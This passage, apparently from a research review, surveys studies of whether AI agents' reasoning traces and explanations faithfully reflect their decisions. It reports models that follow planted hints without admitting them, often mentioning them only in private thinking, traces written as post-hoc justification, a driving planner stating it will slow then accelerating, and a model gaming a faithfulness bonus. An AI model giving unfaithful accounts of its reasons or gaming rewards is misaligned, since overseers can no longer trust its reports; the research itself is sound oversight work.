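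Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, by training two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. Mayne and colleagues, however, had found that a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's. Both results could be true if an outsider can learn a model's apparent self-knowledge from enough examples of its behaviour. In that case, a separate explainer for a robot need not be at a disadvantage, provided its training includes experiments on the robot as well as a record of its moves.

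## Agents that write out reasons before they act

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a reasoning trace comes before the action and can help cause it. But this order alone does not make the trace faithful. The rescue robot's network may have selected east before generating any text, in which case the text only justifies the choice. The heat reading may also influence the decision directly, so that the robot would turn east whatever it wrote.

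### HEX-RL and its knowledge graph

HEX-RL plays text adventure games, in which the player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "take egg". Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2022), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, designed the agent so that its picture of the game would consist of facts a person can read. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the latest description and answers questions such as "Where am I located?" and "What do I have?"
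2. The answers become entries in a knowledge graph, a network of short facts such as "the egg is a treasure", which grows as the agent explores.
3. The software divides the graph into four parts, for the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and locations.
4. The agent's network gives the items in each part attention weights, which set how much each item contributes to the choice of command.
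5. Templates turn the facts with the highest weights into sentences.

On a forest path in the game Zork, the agent chose "go up". The explanation was "I am in the Forest Path now", plus a statement that the player could interact with the trees. This describes the scene but gives no reason for going up, so a second method searches hundreds of recorded games for one. It estimates P(A | B), the probability that step A occurs in a game given that step B does. A player can't open the egg without first taking it, so P(take egg | open egg) is 1, and opening the egg becomes a reason for taking it. Further filters keep the steps that a human player would probably connect, and those that share an object or a place or matter for the score. For the forest path, the resulting explanation is that the agent had to go up in order to take the egg.

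This second kind of explanation is post-hoc. Any player has to take the egg before opening it, so the link is a fact about the game and need not be the agent's reason. The sentences about the current scene are closer to the decision because the attention weights take part in computing the command. But the network chooses the command from a sum:

basis for the command = (whole graph and game text) + (weighted facts from the four parts)

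The first term does not pass through the weights that select facts for the explanation, so something in the game's text can influence the command without appearing in the explanation, even in an agent built to be explainable.

Peng and colleagues asked forty people, most of them new to the games, to compare the graph-based sentences with explanations made from words the network had attended to in the game's own text. They preferred the graph-based sentences for understanding the agent's choice and for confidence in it, and by a smaller margin for human-likeness. These ratings measure plausibility, not whether the agent would have chosen a different command without the highlighted fact. The readable design reduced performance only slightly. Across nine games, HEX-RL averaged 28.2% of the maximum score, against 30.8% for the best comparable agent, though its highest scores were slightly better.

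### The shortcut from question to answer

A language model can write reasons freely, without templates or a fixed list of facts. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, and software gives a reward if the answer is right, but nobody scores the trace. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write whatever text came before right answers, whether or not that text helped to produce them.

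Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes that information can take. It can go from the prompt through the trace to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. An ordinary language model has both routes available, since it can still refer to the prompt while it writes the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they set three requirements for a faithful trace:

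- It is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- It is *complete* if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- It is *necessary* if changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose the robot writes, "The heat is stronger to the east, so I will go east." The trace is sufficient because anyone can predict the move from it. It is incomplete if an operator's message recommending east also influenced the robot. It is unnecessary if the robot would have gone east whatever it wrote.

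### Deleting and altering steps

The most direct test of necessity is to remove part of the text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 language models to think step by step, removed one sentence at a time from each response, and asked for the answer again. Their *necessity* score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also supplied each sentence without the others, and the share that restored the original answer is their *sufficiency* score. Here, unlike in the scheme of Jia and colleagues, high sufficiency counts against the text, because it means that one sentence does as well as the whole argument. The two combine into

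score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer, and one sentence alone restores it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28.

| Model | Necessity, judging film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 40% | 91% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 1% |
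| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 74 and 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, medical exam questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems makes models use the steps they write, while most other models do not use theirs.

The 88% score for film reviews is hard to believe, though. When the researchers removed a sentence of reasoning, the prompt still contained the review, and there were only two possible verdicts. To score that high, o4-mini would have to reverse its verdict nearly nine times out of ten on a review it could still read. Given the review and a single sentence of reasoning, it returned its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, whereas a coin toss would have matched it about half the time. Results like these could arise if the software often failed to find a verdict in the reply and counted this as a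 changed answer. The paper does not show that this happened with o4-mini, but it reports a similar kind of error elsewhere. Claude Opus's necessity score for classifying news stories fell from 73% to 3.5% after the researchers corrected the software that read the answers.

The test may also miss some of o4-mini's reasoning. The researchers removed sentences from the explanation in the reply, but the model reasons privately before it replies, and it could do so from scratch each time they asked.

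A low necessity score is also ambiguous. If the robot writes two good reasons for going east, deleting either one changes nothing, even if it relies on both. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a score of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, an absurd number. But their own inequality gives 1,000 as the maximum, not the minimum, and two lines that are each sufficient are enough to bring necessity down to zero. Kimi-K2.5 scored low even though writing out steps clearly helped it. It solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps, yet removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

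Altering a step tests something slightly different from deleting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether incorrect reasoning still constrains what follows. It tests the second by inserting errors and measuring their effect on the rest of the text. If an experimenter changes "east" to "west" in the robot's trace and the robot still goes east, it has either corrected the error or ignored the text.

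How much the written reasons affect a decision also depends on how difficult the decision is. For reviews with one clear cue, removing a sentence from the reasons changed the verdicts of Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B 3 to 18% of the time. For reviews that mixed praise and criticism ("terrible acting but beautiful story"), this rose to 28 to 35%. A model may therefore use its written reasons for a close decision but not for an obvious one.

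*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no result with a graded one borrowed from reinforcement learning. It treats each step of the trace as an action and measures the step's importance as its *advantage*:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, and Q is the same probability after the model writes the step. If the robot's text leads to "east" 60% of the time before a sentence and 90% after it, the sentence has an advantage of 0.3. Researchers can compare this number with how important the sentence looks to a reader of the trace.

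### What happens when the reward covers only the answer

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since o4-mini and GPT-5.4 differ in many other ways. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, before and after training on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. They cut its trace short after every token, which is a word or part of a word, and made it answer at once. Their measure of causal importance is

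CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, p_T is its probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which LangXRL uses to compare a driving agent's decisions. CIR is 0 if the robot gives east a probability of 95% before it writes anything and that probability doesn't change, and high if the probability stays low until the last sentence.

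The second measure tests whether an outsider can follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a trace can leave out steps and still point to one answer.

Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the outsider's score fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes and intersections that led to the answer. On tasks that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it became more accurate, but its text shrank to a vague plan.

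Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as the model that wrote traces, and slightly better on average. On tasks where either measure stayed high, writing traces raised accuracy by 18 points. This control makes the result persuasive because it shows that the model could learn many of the tasks without traces. However, the main experiments used one model with 3 billion parameters, and larger models on harder problems may have fewer shortcuts.

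Two changes helped. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, the researchers first trained the model on traces written by a stronger one, o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 after reward training, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy also finished higher. The other change was to add either measure to the reward:

reward = correctness of the answer + CIR (or the outsider's score)

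This improved both measures without lowering accuracy. Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the network learns from it. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during each update, so the update more easily strengthens the answer's reliance on the trace. In their tests, models trained with such methods produced traces that showed their use of shortcuts more openly.

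Even when a reasoning trace affects the answer, its later steps may not. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked the probability of the answer at each step in several families of reasoning models. The models often went from passing guesses to a stable answer within a single step, well before the trace ended, and the remaining steps didn't change it. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy. If the robot settles on moving east in its third sentence, the next ten may read like careful deliberation but have no effect on the move.

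### Planting a hint

Deletion tests the reasons stated in a trace. To test whether a trace omits a reason, researchers have to know one of the real reasons in advance, so they plant one. They ask a question with and without a misleading hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. Hase and Potts trained a model with a similar cue.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer and improperly obtained information. The share of hint-driven answers whose traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer and 53.9% for a professor's opinion. Chen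 and colleagues, whose design Young followed, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Small differences between such rates mean little, because the rates depend on who decides what counts as an admission. According to Young, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints from a professor, agreement between the methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

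How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is also a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user who asks why the robot turned east might therefore learn about a false tip that misled it, but never about the good tip that it usually follows.

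### Reading the network before the text exists

Neither of these tests reveals whether the model had already decided. For that, researchers use a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read the coming answer from the network's internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the activity at the last token before the reasoning starts, which is the colon after "Let's think step by step". The probe averages the activity over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" (μ_yes) and over those it answered "no" (μ_no), and subtracts one from the other:

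w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question with activity x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A high score means the activity resembles the cases that ended in "yes". The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises work in which such probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks. In that work, steering, which means pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction, changed the answer in more than half of cases. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to an action, the choice of whether to call an outside tool. A probe predicted the choice with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7 to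 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test set, and the reasoning written afterwards often supported the new choice.

That last result is a problem for anyone who relies on the trace, because the researchers' intervention caused the reversal but the trace contained a different explanation. The trace may still have affected the action, since an early leaning can shape the trace, which can then shape the action. Steering changes the early leaning, so it can't distinguish the leaning's direct effect on the action from its effect through the trace.

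A probe that predicts the answer may not have found a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a network must hold a word in some form just before writing it. In its experiments, the probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. Probes that read the network before the trace begins avoid this problem because no answer is about to appear, but they may pick up features of the question that make one answer likely. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the question.

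### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | Delete one sentence from a finished explanation | o4-mini's answer changes in 74–88% of tests on five of six tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Cut the trace short, before and after reward training | The trace's causal importance falls on 19 of 40 tasks |
| Young | Plant a misleading hint | Traces admit it in 40–90% of the cases where it worked, depending on the model |
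| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Probe and steer the network before the trace | Steering reverses the choice in 7–79% of examples |

The first two results are compatible. Basu and Chakraborty report that some reward-trained models depend on their steps. Yu and colleagues report that reward training does not guarantee this, so it can still happen in some models and tasks. Both found strong dependence in some mathematics, where a later step needs the number from an earlier one. DeepSeek-R1 also scored far higher on mathematics than on film reviews.

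The evidence is weak for the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is what separates models that use their reasoning steps from those that don't. Grok-4's developer had not disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, so Basu and Chakraborty placed it among the models without reinforcement learning because of how it behaved, which makes their argument partly circular. They also counted GPT-OSS-120B, with necessity scores of 0.3% and 11%, as a general-purpose model, but Young lists it as trained by reinforcement learning. The before-and-after comparison by Yu and colleagues is better evidence on this point, although it used a small model.

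Probes and deletion tests can give different results because they examine the model at different moments. A probe may find that the model leans towards one answer before it starts writing the trace, but deleting part of the trace may still change the outcome because the leaning was weak. Hint tests measure whether the trace is complete, and a trace can be incomplete even if the model depends on every sentence in it.

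Measures of reasoning traces sometimes still disagree when the models and questions are the same. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B admitted the hint in 89.4% of its traces and the other model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored higher on measures of how well the trace determined the answer and how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the trace. But the DeepSeek-R1 version scored higher on a measure of how far the answer shifted when the trace was completely hidden, even though it admitted the hint less often.

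None of this explains o4-mini's 88% on film reviews. Until somebody checks the individual replies, DeepSeek-R1's mathematics results are a safer example of steps that matter.

### What a reader of the answer misses

The admission rates above come mainly from the trace, which many people never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the private thinking and the answer separately for related words in the 10,506 cases where the 12 models had followed a misleading hint.

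| Where the model mentions the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would therefore find the hint in about a third of cases, while someone who also read the thinking would find it in 88%. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest admission rate in the earlier test, so that model is one of the least open for users who don't read the trace, even though it is one of the most open for developers who do.

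Models most often mentioned the hint in both their thinking and their answer when it was a professor's opinion (58.8% of cases). When the hint was improperly obtained information, they mentioned it only in their thinking in 62.7% of cases. Young suggests that rewarding models based on their answers may teach them to leave anything that would look suspicious out of those answers.

A simpler cause is length, since the thinking often runs to thousands of tokens and a short answer has to omit most of it. The search terms also included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long text. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is consistent. The reader loses the information whether the model hid it or left it out for brevity.

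*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that users of hosted models often get a short summary of the reasoning along with the answer, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. The summary is written after the reasoning trace and describes it. If the robot's trace mentioned the operator's tip once among forty sentences about heat and rubble, a summary could easily drop the one sentence that explained the turn. Young's study used models that supplied their full thinking, so it doesn't measure how often summaries leave out a hint.

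### Pinocchio and driving planners

When a self-driving car writes that it is slowing down and then accelerates, the mismatch can have physical consequences, unlike one in a mathematical or multiple-choice answer. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied driving planners that take camera images and write a short reasoning trace before producing a path for the car. They first compared two versions of an existing planner, Alpamayo, on 200 driving scenes. The version with additional reinforcement learning often planned more accurate paths even when its reasoning was no better, or was worse.

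They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to find contradictions. The planner's trace has three parts, a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right", and the path follows. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five links holds:

1. The description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
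4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the justification.

The last check catches a path that technically performs the manoeuvre but ignores the reason for it. Leaving aside a third, equally weighted term for correct formatting, the reward is

reward = −(error of the path) + sum of log c over the five links

where c is Pinocchio's probability for a link. A link with a probability of 0.9 costs the planner only 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, so a single blatant contradiction outweighs several minor doubts. Unlike a reward for the final answer, this one reaches the intermediate text directly.

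The researchers trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | All five links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of annotated examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent planner, but the path error was about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward. Pinocchio's lead over the reward for expert-like reasoning is small and may be inflated, because another model, Gemini, both labelled the examples from which Pinocchio learned and judged the final consistency. The planner may therefore have learned partly to match Gemini's judgements. In a check on 100 traces, those judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on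 the link.

A harder test used 66 scenes into which the researchers had edited a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. In one scene, the planner trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up, while the Pinocchio planner braked. Across all 66, the Pinocchio planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for each of the others. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

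They also accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A planner could compute its path directly from the image and write a trace that agrees with it at all five links, and Pinocchio would score that trace as fully consistent. Ruling this out would require changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the trace and checking whether the car turns. Consistency still helps passengers, because a car that does what it has just announced is easier to predict.

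### Why2Speak and the decision to stay silent

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) study an assistant that follows a group conversation and chooses at each moment whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice in only about 13% of cases, such as when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without a reasoning trace, so they could compare the two modes in the same network.

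The untrained model spoke almost every time when it didn't write a trace. Writing one made it more selective, but it then missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken. A version trained to decide directly missed only 8% and had the best overall score of the Qwen3-8B versions, but it gave no reasons. Making this version write a trace lowered its score below the untrained model's. Users of such an assistant would have to accept worse decisions if they wanted reasons.

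When the model wrote a reasoning trace, it seems to have formed its decision while writing. A probe that predicted the decision from the model's internal activity before the trace scored 0.66, little better than a classifier that read only the conversation, which scored 0.63. The probe's score was about the same three-quarters of the way through the trace, then reached 0.98 by the end. In the version trained to decide directly, a probe at the same starting point scored 0.997. This is some of the better evidence that a trace can be more than a justification for a decision already made, though the late jump could partly reflect the word the model was about to write.

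The study also shows that a test that cuts a trace short can overstate how much decisions depend on the reasoning. Removing the second half of the trace changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking every time. Mendi and Bent attribute the difference of 12.6 percentage points to what the reasoning said, a modest but statistically reliable effect.

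This flaw spoiled an attempt to train for faithfulness. The researchers gave a 30% bonus for a correct decision that changed when they cut the trace short. The model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of text, whatever it said, and it did not come to depend more on the content. Results also varied more between training runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, so a single run could have falsely suggested success.

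The stated reasons did appear to improve. Each conversation belonged to one of five categories, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and GPT-5 classified the reason given in each trace. The share of reasons in the right category rose from 0.378 before training to 0.425 after training with a reward for correct decisions, and to 0.474 with the bonus added. Even the size of this improvement is doubtful, because two people who classified 120 of the traces chose the same category only 38% of the time.

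Even when the stated reason is in the correct category, it may not be why the assistant spoke. The assistant can correctly name the group's factual error but have spoken up because of something else, such as a pause. Mendi and Bent used another probe to look for the stated reason inside the network. At the end of the untrained model's trace, the probe's output matched the stated category more often than the correct one, but the probe may have been detecting the reason the network had just written. They found no reliable sign of the stated reason before the trace began.

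## Checking an explanation against the policy

Researchers can test a reasoning trace by deleting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. This doesn't work for a post-hoc explanation, because the explainer writes it after the agent has acted. A tester instead has to compare the explanation with the agent's surroundings and with what the agent does when its situation changes. Readers can't be relied on to do this unaided, since participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not reliably spot false statements.

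### One claim at a time

Suppose the rescue robot's explainer generates, "There is a survivor in the east ward. Going east gives an 80% chance of reaching them. The robot went east because the heat reading is stronger there." Each sentence is a different kind of claim and needs its own test.

| Claim | Subject | Test |
|---|---|---|
| There is a survivor in the east ward | The surroundings | Compare it with the map, the simulator's records or what rescuers found |
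| Going east gives an 80% chance | The action's consequences | Simulate many runs that start by going east, and count the successes |
| The robot went east because of the heat | The agent's reasons | Change the heat reading, leave everything else alone and run the policy again |

Counting runs gives only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 80%, 100 runs will usually produce between 72 and 88 successes, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 50% but not from 75%.

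Only the third test can expose a false reason in an otherwise correct explanation. Researchers with access to the network can also change a feature inside it, as Ahmed and colleagues did by clamping.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of check in a system called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation, lists the claims in it and notes the evidence for each. It then tests any claim that rests on its own general knowledge or on an approximate explanation tool, using up to three calls per claim to tools that run the agent itself. One tool edits the state and returns the agent's new decision, and another searches for a change that would make the agent act differently. The language model marks each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive. It then removes or rewrites the refuted claims, and omits the inconclusive ones or states them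 with caution.

As with deleted steps in a reasoning trace, a true claim can fail this test when the agent has a second sufficient reason for the same move. Comparing action values is a more sensitive test than comparing actions. If removing the heat lowers the value of going east from 4 to 2.2, and the value of going west stays at 1.5, the robot still goes east, but the heat clearly mattered.

Kim, Mun and colleagues tested FAX on three agents trained with different rewards in the survival game Crafter. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions about what the agent would do after a specific change to the state. Software then made each change and ran the agent. Across 41 questions, the share of correct predictions was 0.46 with FAX, 0.17 without its checking stage, and 0.18 when the language model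 reviewed its own draft without tests. All versions scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so a reader could not have told them apart by their style.

The 0.46 is a prediction score, not the share of statements that are true. It may also overstate FAX's performance, because FAX checks its claims by editing states and is then tested on edited states. An explanation that reports the result of an edit can make a test question easy to answer. In a separate test on ordinary classifiers, the researchers gave less credit for predictions copied from the explanation, and FAX scored 0.70, against 0.71 without the checking stage. That test was easier, since random explanations would score about 0.5, so it doesn't overturn the Crafter result. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not give the unchecked version the same number of extra queries to the agent. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question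 with checking and 14,900 without it.

### Agreement with a surrogate

An explanation written from a surrogate can go wrong in two places. The surrogate may misrepresent the policy, and the text may misrepresent the surrogate. The usual measure of the surrogate is

agreement = states where surrogate and policy choose the same action ÷ all states tested

Suppose a decision tree picks the same move as the robot in 90% of states, and a language model describes the tree's path correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of explanations start from the right move and describe the tree correctly. Without independence, the figure could range only from 85%, if every wording error fell on a state where the tree was right, to 90%, if every one fell on a state where the tree was wrong. A system that gives no explanation when the tree's move differs from the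 robot's, like that of Zhang and colleagues, would explain only 90% of moves, but about 95% of those explanations would describe the tree correctly.

These percentages do not show whether the tree chooses actions by the same rules as the robot. Kim, Mun and colleagues give an example of two Crafter agents that choose the same action in the same state by different rules. A surrogate of one agent would match the other's action in that state but misdescribe how the other chose it.

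High agreement can also be trivial. If the robot goes straight ahead in 90% of states, a surrogate that always goes straight ahead scores 90% but misses every turn, and the turns are what people ask about. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report an extreme case in *ReShap*, where one of their agents for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man only ever took one action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. A tester can guard against this by comparing the surrogate with a rule that always picks the most common action, and by reporting agreement separately for rare actions.

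Qian and colleagues also measured how well each surrogate played when it took over from the agent. These are their results for one agent in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent | Score, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Logistic regression gives each action a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the action with the highest sum. It agreed with the agent less often than the tree did but scored over four times as much, probably because a few wrong moves near the ground lower the score more than many harmless ones higher up. Qian and colleagues therefore treat the score as their main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with a simpler one. If the goal is to explain the agent, a surrogate that scores twice as much as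 the agent also imitates it poorly, because it must avoid some of the agent's mistakes and its rules would not explain them.

Even a tree that matches both the actions and the score may not yield a meaningful explanation. The trees for Ms. Pac-Man use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One path chooses action 7 when number 13 is above 0.81, number 7 is at most 1.97 and number 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn such trees into prose, but nobody had established what the numbers represent in the game, so any mention of ghosts or pellets would be a guess.

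A stricter check compares more than actions. *xSRL* (2024) studies agents that switch between a task policy and a safety policy. It measures how well a summary graph matches the agent's actions, the policy in control, and the agent's estimates of risk and task reward. A graph could predict "brake" correctly and still fail because it attributed the braking to the wrong policy. But the problem of common answers applies here too, since the best match on which policy was in control, 94.7%, came from an agent that used its task policy most of the time.

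Changing the test states can expose a surrogate that relies on the wrong features. If a tester swaps the hospital's room numbers in the simulator and leaves the heat where it is, the output of a tree that relies on even room numbers will change, while the robot's choice will stay the same.

### Exact answers from a model checker

Tests like these need somebody to know the right answer. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, get it from a probabilistic model checker, a program that works through every state of a small environment and calculates exact probabilities. The program needs a complete description of the environment, including the chance of each result of each action. From this it finds the best possible chance of reaching the goal:

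Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), where V(s) is the highest Q(s, a)

P is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V is the chance of success from a state if the agent acts optimally. Suppose that when the robot moves east, it reaches the corridor with probability 0.8 and slips into a side room with probability 0.2. If its chance of success is 0.9 from the corridor and 0.4 from the side room, then Q for east is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Q is an ordinary action value with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no discounting.

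Gross and Spieker then put ten types of question to language models and graded the answers against these numbers.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? Must every successful run pass through here? |
| The actions in one state | Which is best? Which is worst? What is the full order? |
| A group of states | Does it contain a state that every successful run must pass through? Does it contain a dead end? |
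| Two states | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which one must every successful run pass through? |

The software picks questions with high estimated difficulty. For questions about the best action, for example, difficulty is 1 minus the share of available actions that are optimal, so a state with one optimal action out of four scores 0.75. The seven environments include a slippery grid, two classic puzzles, a stock market, a factory schedule and a dam.

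Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, scored 0.85 on average, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70. Random answers scored 0.51, and the very small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. On randomly chosen questions, Gemma 3 1B did about as well as random guessing (0.55 against 0.54), so its below-chance result depends on the selection of hard cases. The models did worst at finding a dead end in a group of states and naming the worst action, which are serious weaknesses in an explainer that has to warn people about danger.

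The averages are less precise than they look. The paper describes scoring probability answers as either right or wrong, but random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on those questions, which suggests that near misses earned partial credit. In four environments, every model, including the random one, scored exactly 0 or 1 when asked which of two states is safer, probably because each score was based on a single pair of states.

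The questions also concern the best possible behaviour, whereas an explanation concerns a particular agent. A model may correctly identify east as the best move and still be unable to explain why a badly trained robot went west. Gross and Spieker regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. It is necessary only if the explainer relies on its own understanding of the environment, since a template that copies the agent's action values can report them truthfully without any. The experiments did not grade claims about a particular agent, but the same method could be used to do so, because the model checker can fix the policy and calculate that agent's chance of success.

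Gross and Spieker hope that results from small environments indicate how far to trust the same language models where no exact answer exists. Qwen3.5's scores suggest caution. It scored 0.99 on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle and 0.98 on the water jug puzzle, but only 0.74 on the dam and 0.59 on the factory schedule. The puzzles may be easier, but they are also famous and must have appeared many times in the model's training data.

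### Explaining or remembering

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested whether language models' explanations depended on familiarity with the game. They collected 47 failures by agents crossing a frozen lake and 44 by agents in Lunar Lander, and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. For Lunar Lander, they also wrote a disguised version of the prompt that left out the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the lander's position, speed and angle.

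GPT-5 judged the explanations, scoring correctness against a human's account of the failure. When the game was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower for correctness but higher for concision and helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1's scores improved on every measure. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied on memory of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the record it was given.

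The evidence for this is weak. The differences were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that the disguise may have been too weak to block memory. Correctness could also fall for a reason other than memory, because knowing that the numbers describe a spacecraft helps anyone interpret them. GPT-5 also judged its own answers along with those of the other models. The study gives stronger evidence that adding the environment's full documentation to the prompt made the explanations worse overall, mainly because they became longer and followed instructions less closely.

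A stricter test would make the language model's remembered answer wrong. Kim, Mun and colleagues did this with three ordinary classifiers, including one that predicts diabetes. They removed the input that common knowledge most strongly links to the answer (blood glucose, for diabetes) and retrained each classifier without it. A language model with no access to the classifiers had scored 0.74 at explaining the originals, higher than FAX. On the retrained classifiers, its score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's results table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX stayed at about 0.7. The size of the drop is uncertain because it came mainly from one of the three datasets. But the original score of 0.74 shows that a language model can do well on a faithfulness test using only its knowledge of the subject, without knowing anything about the system it is supposed to explain.

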